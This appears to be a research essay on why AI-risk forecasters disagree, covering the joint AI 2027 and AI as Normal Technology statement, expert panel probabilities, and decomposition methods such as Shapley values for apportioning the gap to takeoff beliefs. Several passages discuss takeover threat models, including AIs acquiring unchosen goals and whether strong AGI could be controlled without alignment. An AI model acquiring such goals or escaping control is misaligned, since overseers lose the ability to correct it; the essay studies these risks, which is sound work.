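### Opponents writing together

In November 2025, Asterisk published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement by two groups with opposed expectations about AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who worked on *AI 2027*, expect AI to transform the world radically within a decade. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, expect it to spread gradually, as electricity and the internet did.

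The statement lists 11 points of agreement. Five are about how AI will develop. Both sides think that AI will remain a normal technology until "strong AGI", meaning systems that can learn, adapt and work alone at least as well as the best humans. They also agree that if strong AGI came within a decade, the result wouldn't be normal. The other six are mostly about policy. Both sides consider alignment unsolved, want developers to treat every AI as possibly misaligned, support independent audits, and think that a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous.

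Six disputes remain:

- whether automating AI research would cause an intelligence explosion or run into limits such as a lack of real-world data;
- whether developers can build strong AGI in a laboratory, or only through a slower process of feedback from the world;
- how far benchmark scores overstate AI's usefulness;
- how long AI will keep failing at ordinary tasks such as booking a flight;
- how quickly AI will take over people's work;
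- whether people could control strong AGI without aligning it.

All but the last are at least partly about pace. The first two are about an intelligence explosion, the next two are mainly about when powerful AI will arrive, and the fifth is about economic takeoff speed. None requires believing in sharp capability gains, because the *AI 2027* group also expects progress to be continuous. The dispute between Yudkowsky and Christiano, by contrast, is mainly about whether gains will be sharp.

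Speed looks less dominant when one side lists the disagreements alone. In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the *AI 2027* side disputes six of Kapoor and Narayanan's claims. Only two are about speed: that advanced AI will spread slowly, and that there are strict limits on how fast AI can progress. The others include that superintelligence is meaningless or impossible, and that society should give speculative risks a low priority. The joint statement mostly compares expectations for the next few years, so it brings out differences about pace.

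The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists takeoff and the spread of AI through the economy as separate but related cruxes. People who expect a gradual takeoff generally think AI's abilities and its use will grow together, while those who expect a rapid one think its abilities could get far ahead of its use.

The joint statement grew out of a two-day workshop in July 2025, where participants looked for strongly held disagreements about the near term and were surprised to find none. The 2023 forecasting study had much the same difficulty. The statement shows that the two sides disagree about speed, but it gives no estimates of the risk of catastrophe, so it doesn't show how much this disagreement affects how worried they are. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement,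 which makes recursive self-improvement a crux for their general view of AI.

### What experts say about rapid progress

In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), 20 of the 25 researchers interviewed named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. The researchers largely agreed that AI would progress from assistant to autonomous developer, but disagreed about what would happen next. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the leading companies. Because the interviews were about this subject, the figure doesn't show how many researchers would have raised the risk unprompted.

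The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gives a better idea of how much speed matters, because it asks for probabilities under different rates of progress as well as for reasons. Between May and June 2026, panellists estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives these medians for the experts:

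| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Without either assumption, the experts' medians were 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). An expert with those median beliefs who became sure of rapid progress would therefore raise their 2050 estimate from 2% to 5%. This increase is substantial but small compared with the roughly 170-fold difference between the concerned experts and sceptics of 2023, even allowing for the different definitions of catastrophe. The scenarios also describe what AI can do by a certain date, so they combine early arrival with fast takeoff.

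Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that speed matters because rapid progress leaves less time for policy and society to adapt. They disagreed about whether a catastrophe would kill a tenth of humanity, because some expected earlier warning events to lead to protective rules. So forecasters disagree about how well society would respond even when the question fixes the rate of progress.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the panel's first report, analysed 1.7 million words of experts' reasons for their forecasts. It found that disagreement between experts accounts for only about half of the variation in those forecasts. The other half is each expert's own uncertainty, which public arguments between confident people tend to hide.

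### Why stated reasons can mislead

The reasons people give for an estimate may not be what led them to it. People may start with a general feeling about how often the world changes drastically and look for arguments afterwards. They may also choose the reasons their audience is most likely to accept, or leave out whatever seems too obvious to mention. On the podcast, guests stated 95% of their forecasts outright but left more than 40% of their value judgements implicit.

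The same fact can also support opposite forecasts. When the panel estimated how soon a major government would restrict the release of an AI model, those who expected it early pointed to Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model, which they took as a sign that AI had become dangerous enough to prompt restrictions. Those who expected it late argued that such voluntary restraint makes government action less necessary. Since both groups cited the same decision, their disagreement must come from what they already believed about governments and companies.

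People can also agree on a statement for different reasons. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns that automated AI research could make AI advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control it. One signatory wrote about the need for companies to coordinate, and another about making sure the technology serves the public interest. Someone who only counted signatures would assume that both hold the same belief about an intelligence explosion and consider it equally important.

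A survey that counts experts' stated reasons could badly misidentify their cruxes. In a hypothetical example, Grace puts the risk at 1% and says this is because progress will be gradual. But her estimate really comes from her distrust of all predictions of doom, so if she became convinced that takeoff would be fast, it would rise only to 2%. Henry puts the risk at 40% and talks only about misaligned goals. If he became convinced that takeoff would be gradual, he would expect developers to correct those goals in time, and his estimate would fall to 15%. The survey would list takeoff as a crux for Grace and not for Henry, although it affects his estimate far more.

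Asking both of them for their estimates under each kind of takeoff would reveal this, if they can predict their own reactions. The 2023 study gives some reason to doubt that they can.

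## Correlated cruxes and the share of the gap that takeoff explains

Once two people, such as Grace and Henry, have said how much risk they expect under each kind of takeoff, we can calculate how much of the gap between their estimates comes from takeoff. We replace the first person's belief about takeoff with the second's, keep the first person's other beliefs fixed, and see how far the first person's estimate moves towards the second's. Takeoff's explained share is that movement as a percentage of the gap.

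### Swapping one belief

Take an invented pessimist and moderate. A "sharp" takeoff here is one in which abilities jump and alignment doesn't keep up.

| | Pessimist | Moderate |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a sharp takeoff | 80% | 20% |
| Risk of catastrophe if takeoff is sharp | 95% | 40% |
| Risk of catastrophe if takeoff is gradual | 80% | 10% |
| Overall risk | 92% | 16% |

If the pessimist adopted the moderate's belief about takeoff, their estimate would be 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 80%, or 83%. That closes 9 of the 76 points between them, or 12%. If the moderate adopted the pessimist's belief instead, their estimate would be 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 10%, or 34%. That closes 18 points, or 24%.

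The results differ because a sharp takeoff adds 30 points to the moderate's estimate of the risk but only 15 to the pessimist's, since the pessimist already expects an 80% risk without one. Either swap changes the chance of a sharp takeoff by 60 percentage points, which moves the moderate's estimate by 18 points (60% of 30) and the pessimist's by 9 (60% of 15).

Most of this gap remains after either swap, but the result would be very different if the pessimist put the risk in a gradual takeoff at 20% instead of 80%. This pessimist would start at 80% overall and fall to 35% after adopting the moderate's belief about takeoff, closing 45 points of a 64-point gap, or 70%. The share of the gap that takeoff explains therefore depends heavily on how much risk pessimists see in a gradual takeoff.

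Statisticians call this method the Kitagawa–Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition. The demographer Evelyn Kitagawa used it in 1955 to compare death rates, and the economists Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder applied it to wages in 1973. A typical use is to estimate how much of the pay gap between men and women comes from differences in experience, and how much from employers paying them differently for the same experience. In the invented case, the chance of a sharp takeoff corresponds to experience, and the risk under each kind of takeoff corresponds to pay at a given level of experience.

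The choice of starting person can even reverse the conclusion. *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?* (Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues, 2026) compares deaths among men and women in intensive care. In one group of patients with raised heart rates, the men's death rate was 3.5 percentage points higher. Using women as the reference, the patients' measurements on admission accounted for 2.1 of those points. Using men as the reference, the same measurements accounted for −0.7 points, which would mean they slightly favoured the men. The negative figure could be due to chance, but the researchers proved that such reversals can happen without sampling error. With ordinary linear models, they found at least one reversal in 27 of 139 subsets of the data, and they found more with complex models. They recommend always reporting both directions.

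### Order and averaging

Changing the moderate's beliefs to the pessimist's one step at a time also shows the problem. Changing the takeoff belief first raises the estimate from 16% to 34%, and changing the other beliefs then raises it to 92%, so takeoff accounts for 18 points and everything else for 58. If the other beliefs change first, they raise the estimate from 16% to 83%, which leaves only 9 points for takeoff.

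The two changes would add 18 and 67 points if made separately, or 85 in total, but the gap is only 76. The 9 extra points are an overlap, because someone who already thinks catastrophe is likely has less room to become more worried. *Decomposition scheme matters more than you may think*, a 2021 paper on this method, explains that the original scheme assigns the whole joint effect to one factor or the other, depending on the order. If there is no joint effect, the order makes no difference.

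A common remedy is the *Shapley value* from game theory, which is a belief's average contribution over every possible order of making the changes. With two sets of beliefs there are only two orders, so takeoff gets the average of 9 and 18 points, which is 13.5, or 18% of the gap. Three beliefs have six orders, and ten have about 3.6 million. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026), which applies the method to financial forecasts, notes that each order divides the gap exactly, so the average does too. Koh (2026), in *Model-Agnostic Decomposition of the Difference in Mean Response Between Two Groups*, proves that for linear models a related average equals the difference in the belief multiplied by the average of its two effects. Here that is 60% of 22.5 points, which is again 13.5.

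The average weights every order equally, so it splits the overlap equally. That is a reasonable way to divide the winnings of players who cooperate in a game, but there is no particular reason to divide a disagreement that way. The average can also hide what people want to know. Someone who wonders what would happen if pessimists came to expect a gradual takeoff needs the 12% figure, because the 18% figure describes neither side's reaction. Quintero and colleagues make the stronger objection that averaging the two directions hides the most important result when they have opposite signs.

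### The choice of scale

Percentage points are only one way to measure a change of belief. Moving from 1% to 2% is a change of one point but also a doubling of the risk, and moving from 99% to 98% doubles the chance of survival. The invented pair's beliefs give these explained shares on four scales:

| Scale | Pessimist adopts the moderate's takeoff belief | Moderate adopts the pessimist's | Average |
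|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 12% | 24% | 18% |
| Logarithm of the risk | 6% | 43% | 24% |
| Logarithm of the chance of survival | 32% | 10% | 21% |
| Logarithm of the odds | 21% | 24% | 23% |

On the second scale, the moderate's move is large because it more than doubles the risk, from 16% to 34%. On the third, the pessimist's move is larger because it more than doubles the chance of survival, from 8% to 17%.

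Percentage points suit decisions about how many lives a policy would save in expectation. Odds are more natural for comparing beliefs, because equally strong evidence multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor. They also treat risk and survival alike. But 21% and 24% are close on that scale partly because of the numbers used here, and other pairs would show a wider difference. The logarithmic shares for Carlsmith's premises avoided the problem of direction only because his estimate is a plain product. An overall risk that averages over two kinds of takeoff is a sum, so the order matters even after taking logarithms.

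### The forecasters' beliefs about growth

The 2023 forecasting study's question about transformative growth is a real example, though it concerns economic growth and the timing of AI more than sharp gains. The concerned group's medians were a 43% chance of such growth by 2070, a 26% risk of catastrophe with it and a 19.75% risk without it. The sceptics' corresponding medians were 2%, 0.5% and 0.10%. Treating each group's medians as one person's beliefs gives an overall risk of 22.4% for the concerned group and 0.11% for the sceptics.

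If the concerned person adopted the sceptic's growth forecast, their estimate would fall to 19.9%. If the sceptic adopted the concerned person's, theirs would rise to 0.27%. The explained shares are:

| Scale | From the concerned side | From the sceptical side |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 11% | 1% |
| Logarithm of the risk | 2% | 17% |

Growth matters more from the concerned side when the gap is measured in percentage points, but more from the sceptical side when it is measured in logarithms. Someone could truthfully quote 1% to make growth look unimportant or 17% to make it look important. All four figures are fairly small, which is some evidence that the groups' different expectations about growth aren't the main reason for their different estimates of the risk.

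It is only weak evidence, because the medians come from different people and describe nobody in particular. The Forecasting Research Institute has published each participant's forecasts, so anyone can repeat the calculation for all 121 pairs of opponents. Rosenberg and colleagues also discuss four participants in enough detail to show how much the pairs vary. Among the concerned, Vincent gave transformative growth a 35% chance and Stella gave it 52%. Among the sceptics, Ash gave it 2% and Dean 11%. Growth would raise Vincent's and Ash's estimates of the risk and lower Stella's and Dean's. In percentage points, the shares are:

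| Pair | Gap now | If the concerned person adopts the sceptic's growth forecast | If the sceptic adopts the concerned person's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vincent and Ash | 30 points | 51% | 0.4% |
| Vincent and Dean | 29 points | 38% | −0.3% |
| Stella and Ash | 10 points | −95% | 2% |
| Stella and Dean | 9 points | −85% | −2% |

A negative share means that the swap would push the two people further apart. Stella finds growth reassuring, so if she shared Ash's doubts about it, her risk estimate would rise from 10% to 19%, nearly doubling the gap between them. But Ash would move slightly towards Stella by adopting her forecast. The average of the two directions is −46%, which doesn't describe how either person's estimate would change.

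Growth explains half of the gap between Vincent and Ash from Vincent's side, but it narrows the gap between Stella and Ash. The 11% figure from the medians shows neither effect.

### Correlation between people

Participants' forecasts of growth and of catastrophe had a correlation of 0.72, the fourth highest of any question. Squaring this gives 52%, the share of the variation in people's risk estimates that a straight line based on their growth forecasts would account for. This is not the same as the share of the gap that takeoff explains.

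Suppose 11 people all gave growth a 43% chance and catastrophe a 20% chance, and 11 others all gave 2% and 0.1%. The two forecasts would be perfectly correlated. But if each person would keep the same estimate of catastrophe whether or not the growth happened, swapping growth forecasts between the groups would close none of the gap in their catastrophe estimates. The explained share depends on whether one belief affects another in a person's thinking, and a correlation only shows that people tend to hold the two together.

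A high correlation is even less informative in this study, because the two groups were chosen for disagreeing about the risk, so any other belief that separated them would also correlate with their views on the risk. Clusters of opinion in surveys are similarly hard to interpret, even when respondents weren't chosen for disagreeing. A cluster could form because each belief supports the next, because the beliefs have a common source, or because people picked them up from the same friends.

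People's risk estimates can also depend on their views about takeoff without the two being correlated across people. If everyone in a survey thought that a sharp takeoff would triple the risk, but all gave such a takeoff the same 30% chance, takeoff would explain none of their disagreement about risk.

### A common source for several beliefs

A single view of what intelligence is could shape someone's beliefs about takeoff, AI's goals and the value of current research. Someone who thinks general intelligence comes from a compact core of reasoning, which a system either has or mostly lacks, has reason to expect a sudden gain when a system acquires that core. They may also expect the core to bring goals that nobody chose, and doubt that experiments on systems without it are of much use. Someone who thinks intelligence is a large collection of skills, which developers add and correct one by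 one, has reason to disagree on all three points.

A roughly similar difference appears in the older debate between MIRI and Christiano. Issawiki's *MIRI vs Paul research agenda hypotheses* lists three premises behind MIRI's concern. The first is that the earliest AI systems capable of a pivotal act will be good at consequentialist reasoning, which means choosing actions by predicting their consequences. The second is that this reasoning will arise in some part of the system, "packaged with a random goal", because developers won't have built it into the top level, where they could direct it. The third is that powerful systems with such goals will cause a catastrophe.

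None of these premises is about speed, and neither are the hopes that the same page attributes to Christiano. One of those hopes is that a team of aligned agents could be smarter than any of its members and still be aligned. Issawiki notes that this contradicts the premise about random goals, since MIRI would expect the team to acquire a goal of its own at some point. It also describes most of Yudkowsky's objections to Christiano's research as attacks on one of these hopes. If very capable reasoning can come from combining many limited agents, ability could grow as developers add agents and improve how they work together, but if it needs a consequentialist core, ability could arrive more suddenly. So the disagreement about speed may partly result from a deeper one about how capable reasoning works.

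*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* likewise advises decision-makers to look for the models of technological change behind forecasts, instead of averaging the forecasts as if they were independent. It describes three idealised types of forecaster. "Scaling maximalists" think larger versions of today's systems will soon be enough for AGI, "paradigm shift advocates" think AGI needs significant new ideas, and "economic skeptics" doubt that even very capable AI will transform the economy quickly. Real people mix these types, so someone can expect AGI very soon and still be an economic skeptic.

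People can also pick up several beliefs together from those around them. Each group in the 2023 study expected to learn a lot from whether its own side changed its mind, and Rosenberg and colleagues couldn't rule out that some of this was deference. They add that professional training, personality and social incentives might also affect which kinds of argument people trust. If someone got their views on takeoff and on catastrophe from the same colleagues, an argument about takeoff might not change how likely they think catastrophe is, but both views could shift if those colleagues changed their minds.

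### Why "and nothing else" is hard to imagine

A common source can make the explained share misleading. Suppose that the invented pessimist and moderate disagree only about whether intelligence has a compact core. The pessimist is 96% sure that it does, and the moderate gives this a 9% chance. They agree about everything that follows:

| | If there is a core | If there isn't |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a sharp takeoff | 83% | 14% |
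| Risk of catastrophe in a sharp takeoff | 96% | 8% |
| Risk of catastrophe in a gradual takeoff | 96% | 8% |

These figures reproduce every number in the original example to within about one percentage point. For instance, the moderate's probability of a sharp takeoff is 0.09 × 83% + 0.91 × 14%, or about 20%. Learning that takeoff would be sharp would raise their probability of a core from 9% to about 37% and their estimate of the risk to roughly 40%, much as before. But in this version sharpness adds no danger itself and is only evidence of a core. The swap still attributes 12% or 24% of the gap to takeoff, although the whole gap comes from the disagreement about the core.

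What happens to the moderate's estimate depends on *why* they come to give a sharp takeoff an 80% chance:

- If somebody convinces them that intelligence has a core, their estimate rises from 16% to 92%, and the gap disappears.
- If a forecaster they trust tells them that takeoff will probably be sharp but gives no reason, it rises to 34%, as in the original swap.
- If they learn that developers will suddenly get vastly more computing power, which would make takeoff sharp with or without a core, it stays at 16%.

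The moderate ends up with the same belief about takeoff each time, yet the gap closes by 100%, 24% or 0%. The usual calculation corresponds to the case of the trusted forecaster, but people seldom change their minds about takeoff that way. They normally hear an argument about how AI works, which also affects their views on alignment.

So the person in the swap, who has changed their mind about takeoff and nothing else, may not resemble anyone real. The pessimist would have to stop expecting a sudden gain while keeping every belief that led to that expectation. Some people do come close to such mixtures. Kokotajlo expects fairly continuous progress but put the risk at 65% in his review of Carlsmith's report. Kosoy finds a fairly fast takeoff plausible but is more optimistic than Yudkowsky. Their views show that beliefs about takeoff don't determine beliefs about risk, though both may also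 hold unusual beliefs on other matters.

### Whether to give a percentage at all

One response is to report a range. For the invented pair, takeoff explains 12% to 24% of the gap, measured in percentage points, depending on whose belief changes. Reporting the range follows Quintero and colleagues' advice and shows readers that this choice matters. But the range looks more complete than it is. It covers the choice of whose belief changes, and could also cover the choice of scale, but it doesn't cover why the belief changes, which can matter much more.

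Attributing the gap to the common source is better when beliefs come as a set. In the version with a core, that attribution is correct, and the pair would waste their time arguing about takeoff unless they also argued about how intelligence works. But it is too easy to claim that several disagreements are one deep disagreement, so the claim should be tested by checking whether people who agree about the source also agree about most of the rest. The attribution also doesn't explain why people disagree about the source.

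Others may prefer to give up percentages altogether, and they have a good case against any single figure that comes without a scale and a starting person. But it is still useful to know that in the original example, takeoff accounts for less than half of the gap on all four scales and from either starting person, as long as the other beliefs stay fixed. The figures range from 6% to 43%, and no one number in that range is the right one.

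For now, it seems best to give the share as a range, as long as the range comes with a description of what the imagined change of mind involves. An explanation based on a common source should replace the range only once somebody has asked people about that source directly. So far, the evidence for a common source comes mostly from reading what people have written.

### Questions that would narrow the range

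Researchers could learn much more by asking for the risk under each combination of takeoff and civilizational adequacy. With two kinds of takeoff and two kinds of response, each person would give seven probabilities. The invented pessimist and moderate might answer like this:

| | Pessimist | Moderate |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a sharp takeoff | 80% | 20% |
| Chance of an adequate response if takeoff is sharp | 10% | 40% |
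| Chance of an adequate response if takeoff is gradual | 20% | 80% |
| Risk if sharp, with an adequate response | 68% | 10% |
| Risk if sharp, with an inadequate response | 98% | 60% |
| Risk if gradual, with an adequate response | 40% | 5% |
| Risk if gradual, with an inadequate response | 90% | 30% |

The overall risks are still 92% and 16%, but it is now possible to divide the gap between three sets of beliefs. Over the six orders of making the changes, the shares in percentage points are:

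| Belief | Lowest share | Highest share | Shapley average |
|---|---|---|---|
| How likely a sharp takeoff is | 12% | 28% | 21% |
| How likely an adequate response is under each kind of takeoff | 17% | 34% | 21% |
| How high the risk is under each combination | 54% | 68% | 58% |

Neither person's beliefs have changed, but takeoff's average share has risen from 18% to 21% because the calculation now treats the remaining beliefs as two sets instead of one. Researchers should therefore decide how to group the beliefs before they see the answers.

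The seven answers would also show how takeoff affects the risk. A sharp takeoff raises the moderate's estimate from 10% to 40%. The estimate would rise only to 20% if an adequate response were as likely as in a gradual takeoff, so two-thirds of the increase comes from society having less chance to respond. A sharp takeoff raises the pessimist's estimate from 80% to 95%, and only 3 of those 15 points come from the lower chance of an adequate response. Both would say that takeoff matters, but the moderate would be thinking mostly of its effect on institutions and the pessimist of its effect on alignment.

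Nobody can recover these details from the 2023 study's forecasts, because Rosenberg and colleagues asked about one event at a time. When some combinations are missing, researchers can only put bounds on the Shapley shares. *Group Shapley Value and Counterfactual Simulations in a Structural Model* (2024) does this for a model of international trade, in which cheaper shipping accounted for at least about 65% of a rise in exports, but the bounds for tariffs and for the cost of firing workers were wide.

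The bounds can be wide even for someone who is almost certain of catastrophe. If someone puts the risk at 99.5%, as Yudkowsky does, and is 90% sure that takeoff will be sharp, they must put the risk in a gradual takeoff at 95% or more, since otherwise their overall figure would be lower. If they then lowered their probability of a sharp takeoff to one in three, their overall estimate could fall by at most 3 points. But if they were initially 99% sure that takeoff would be sharp, they might put the risk in a gradual one as low as 50%, and the same change could lower their estimate by 33 points. We could distinguish these cases only by asking them directly about gradual takeoff.

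A study that asked these questions would need pessimists as well as moderates, since nobody's final estimate in the 2023 study was above 55%. It should also look for people with unusual combinations of beliefs, such as those who expect both smooth progress and near-certain catastrophe, because their reasons would help show which beliefs can vary independently.

The questions would have to define a sharp takeoff and an adequate response precisely. "Adequate" could mean, for instance, that governments can stop a training run within a week and have done so at least once. It can't mean "good enough to prevent a catastrophe", because the risk with an adequate response would then be zero by definition. People should also answer before they see their colleagues' answers, and spend longer on each question than the ten minutes that most received in the 2023 study.

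Researchers could test for a common source by adding a question about whether general intelligence has a compact core. With three yes-or-no questions, each person would have to give 15 probabilities instead of seven, which is demanding but possible in an hour or two. If people's estimates of the risk hardly changed with takeoff, whether they assumed a core or not, takeoff would be mostly a sign of the deeper disagreement. If a sharp takeoff still raised their estimates a lot under both assumptions, takeoff would be a crux in its own right.
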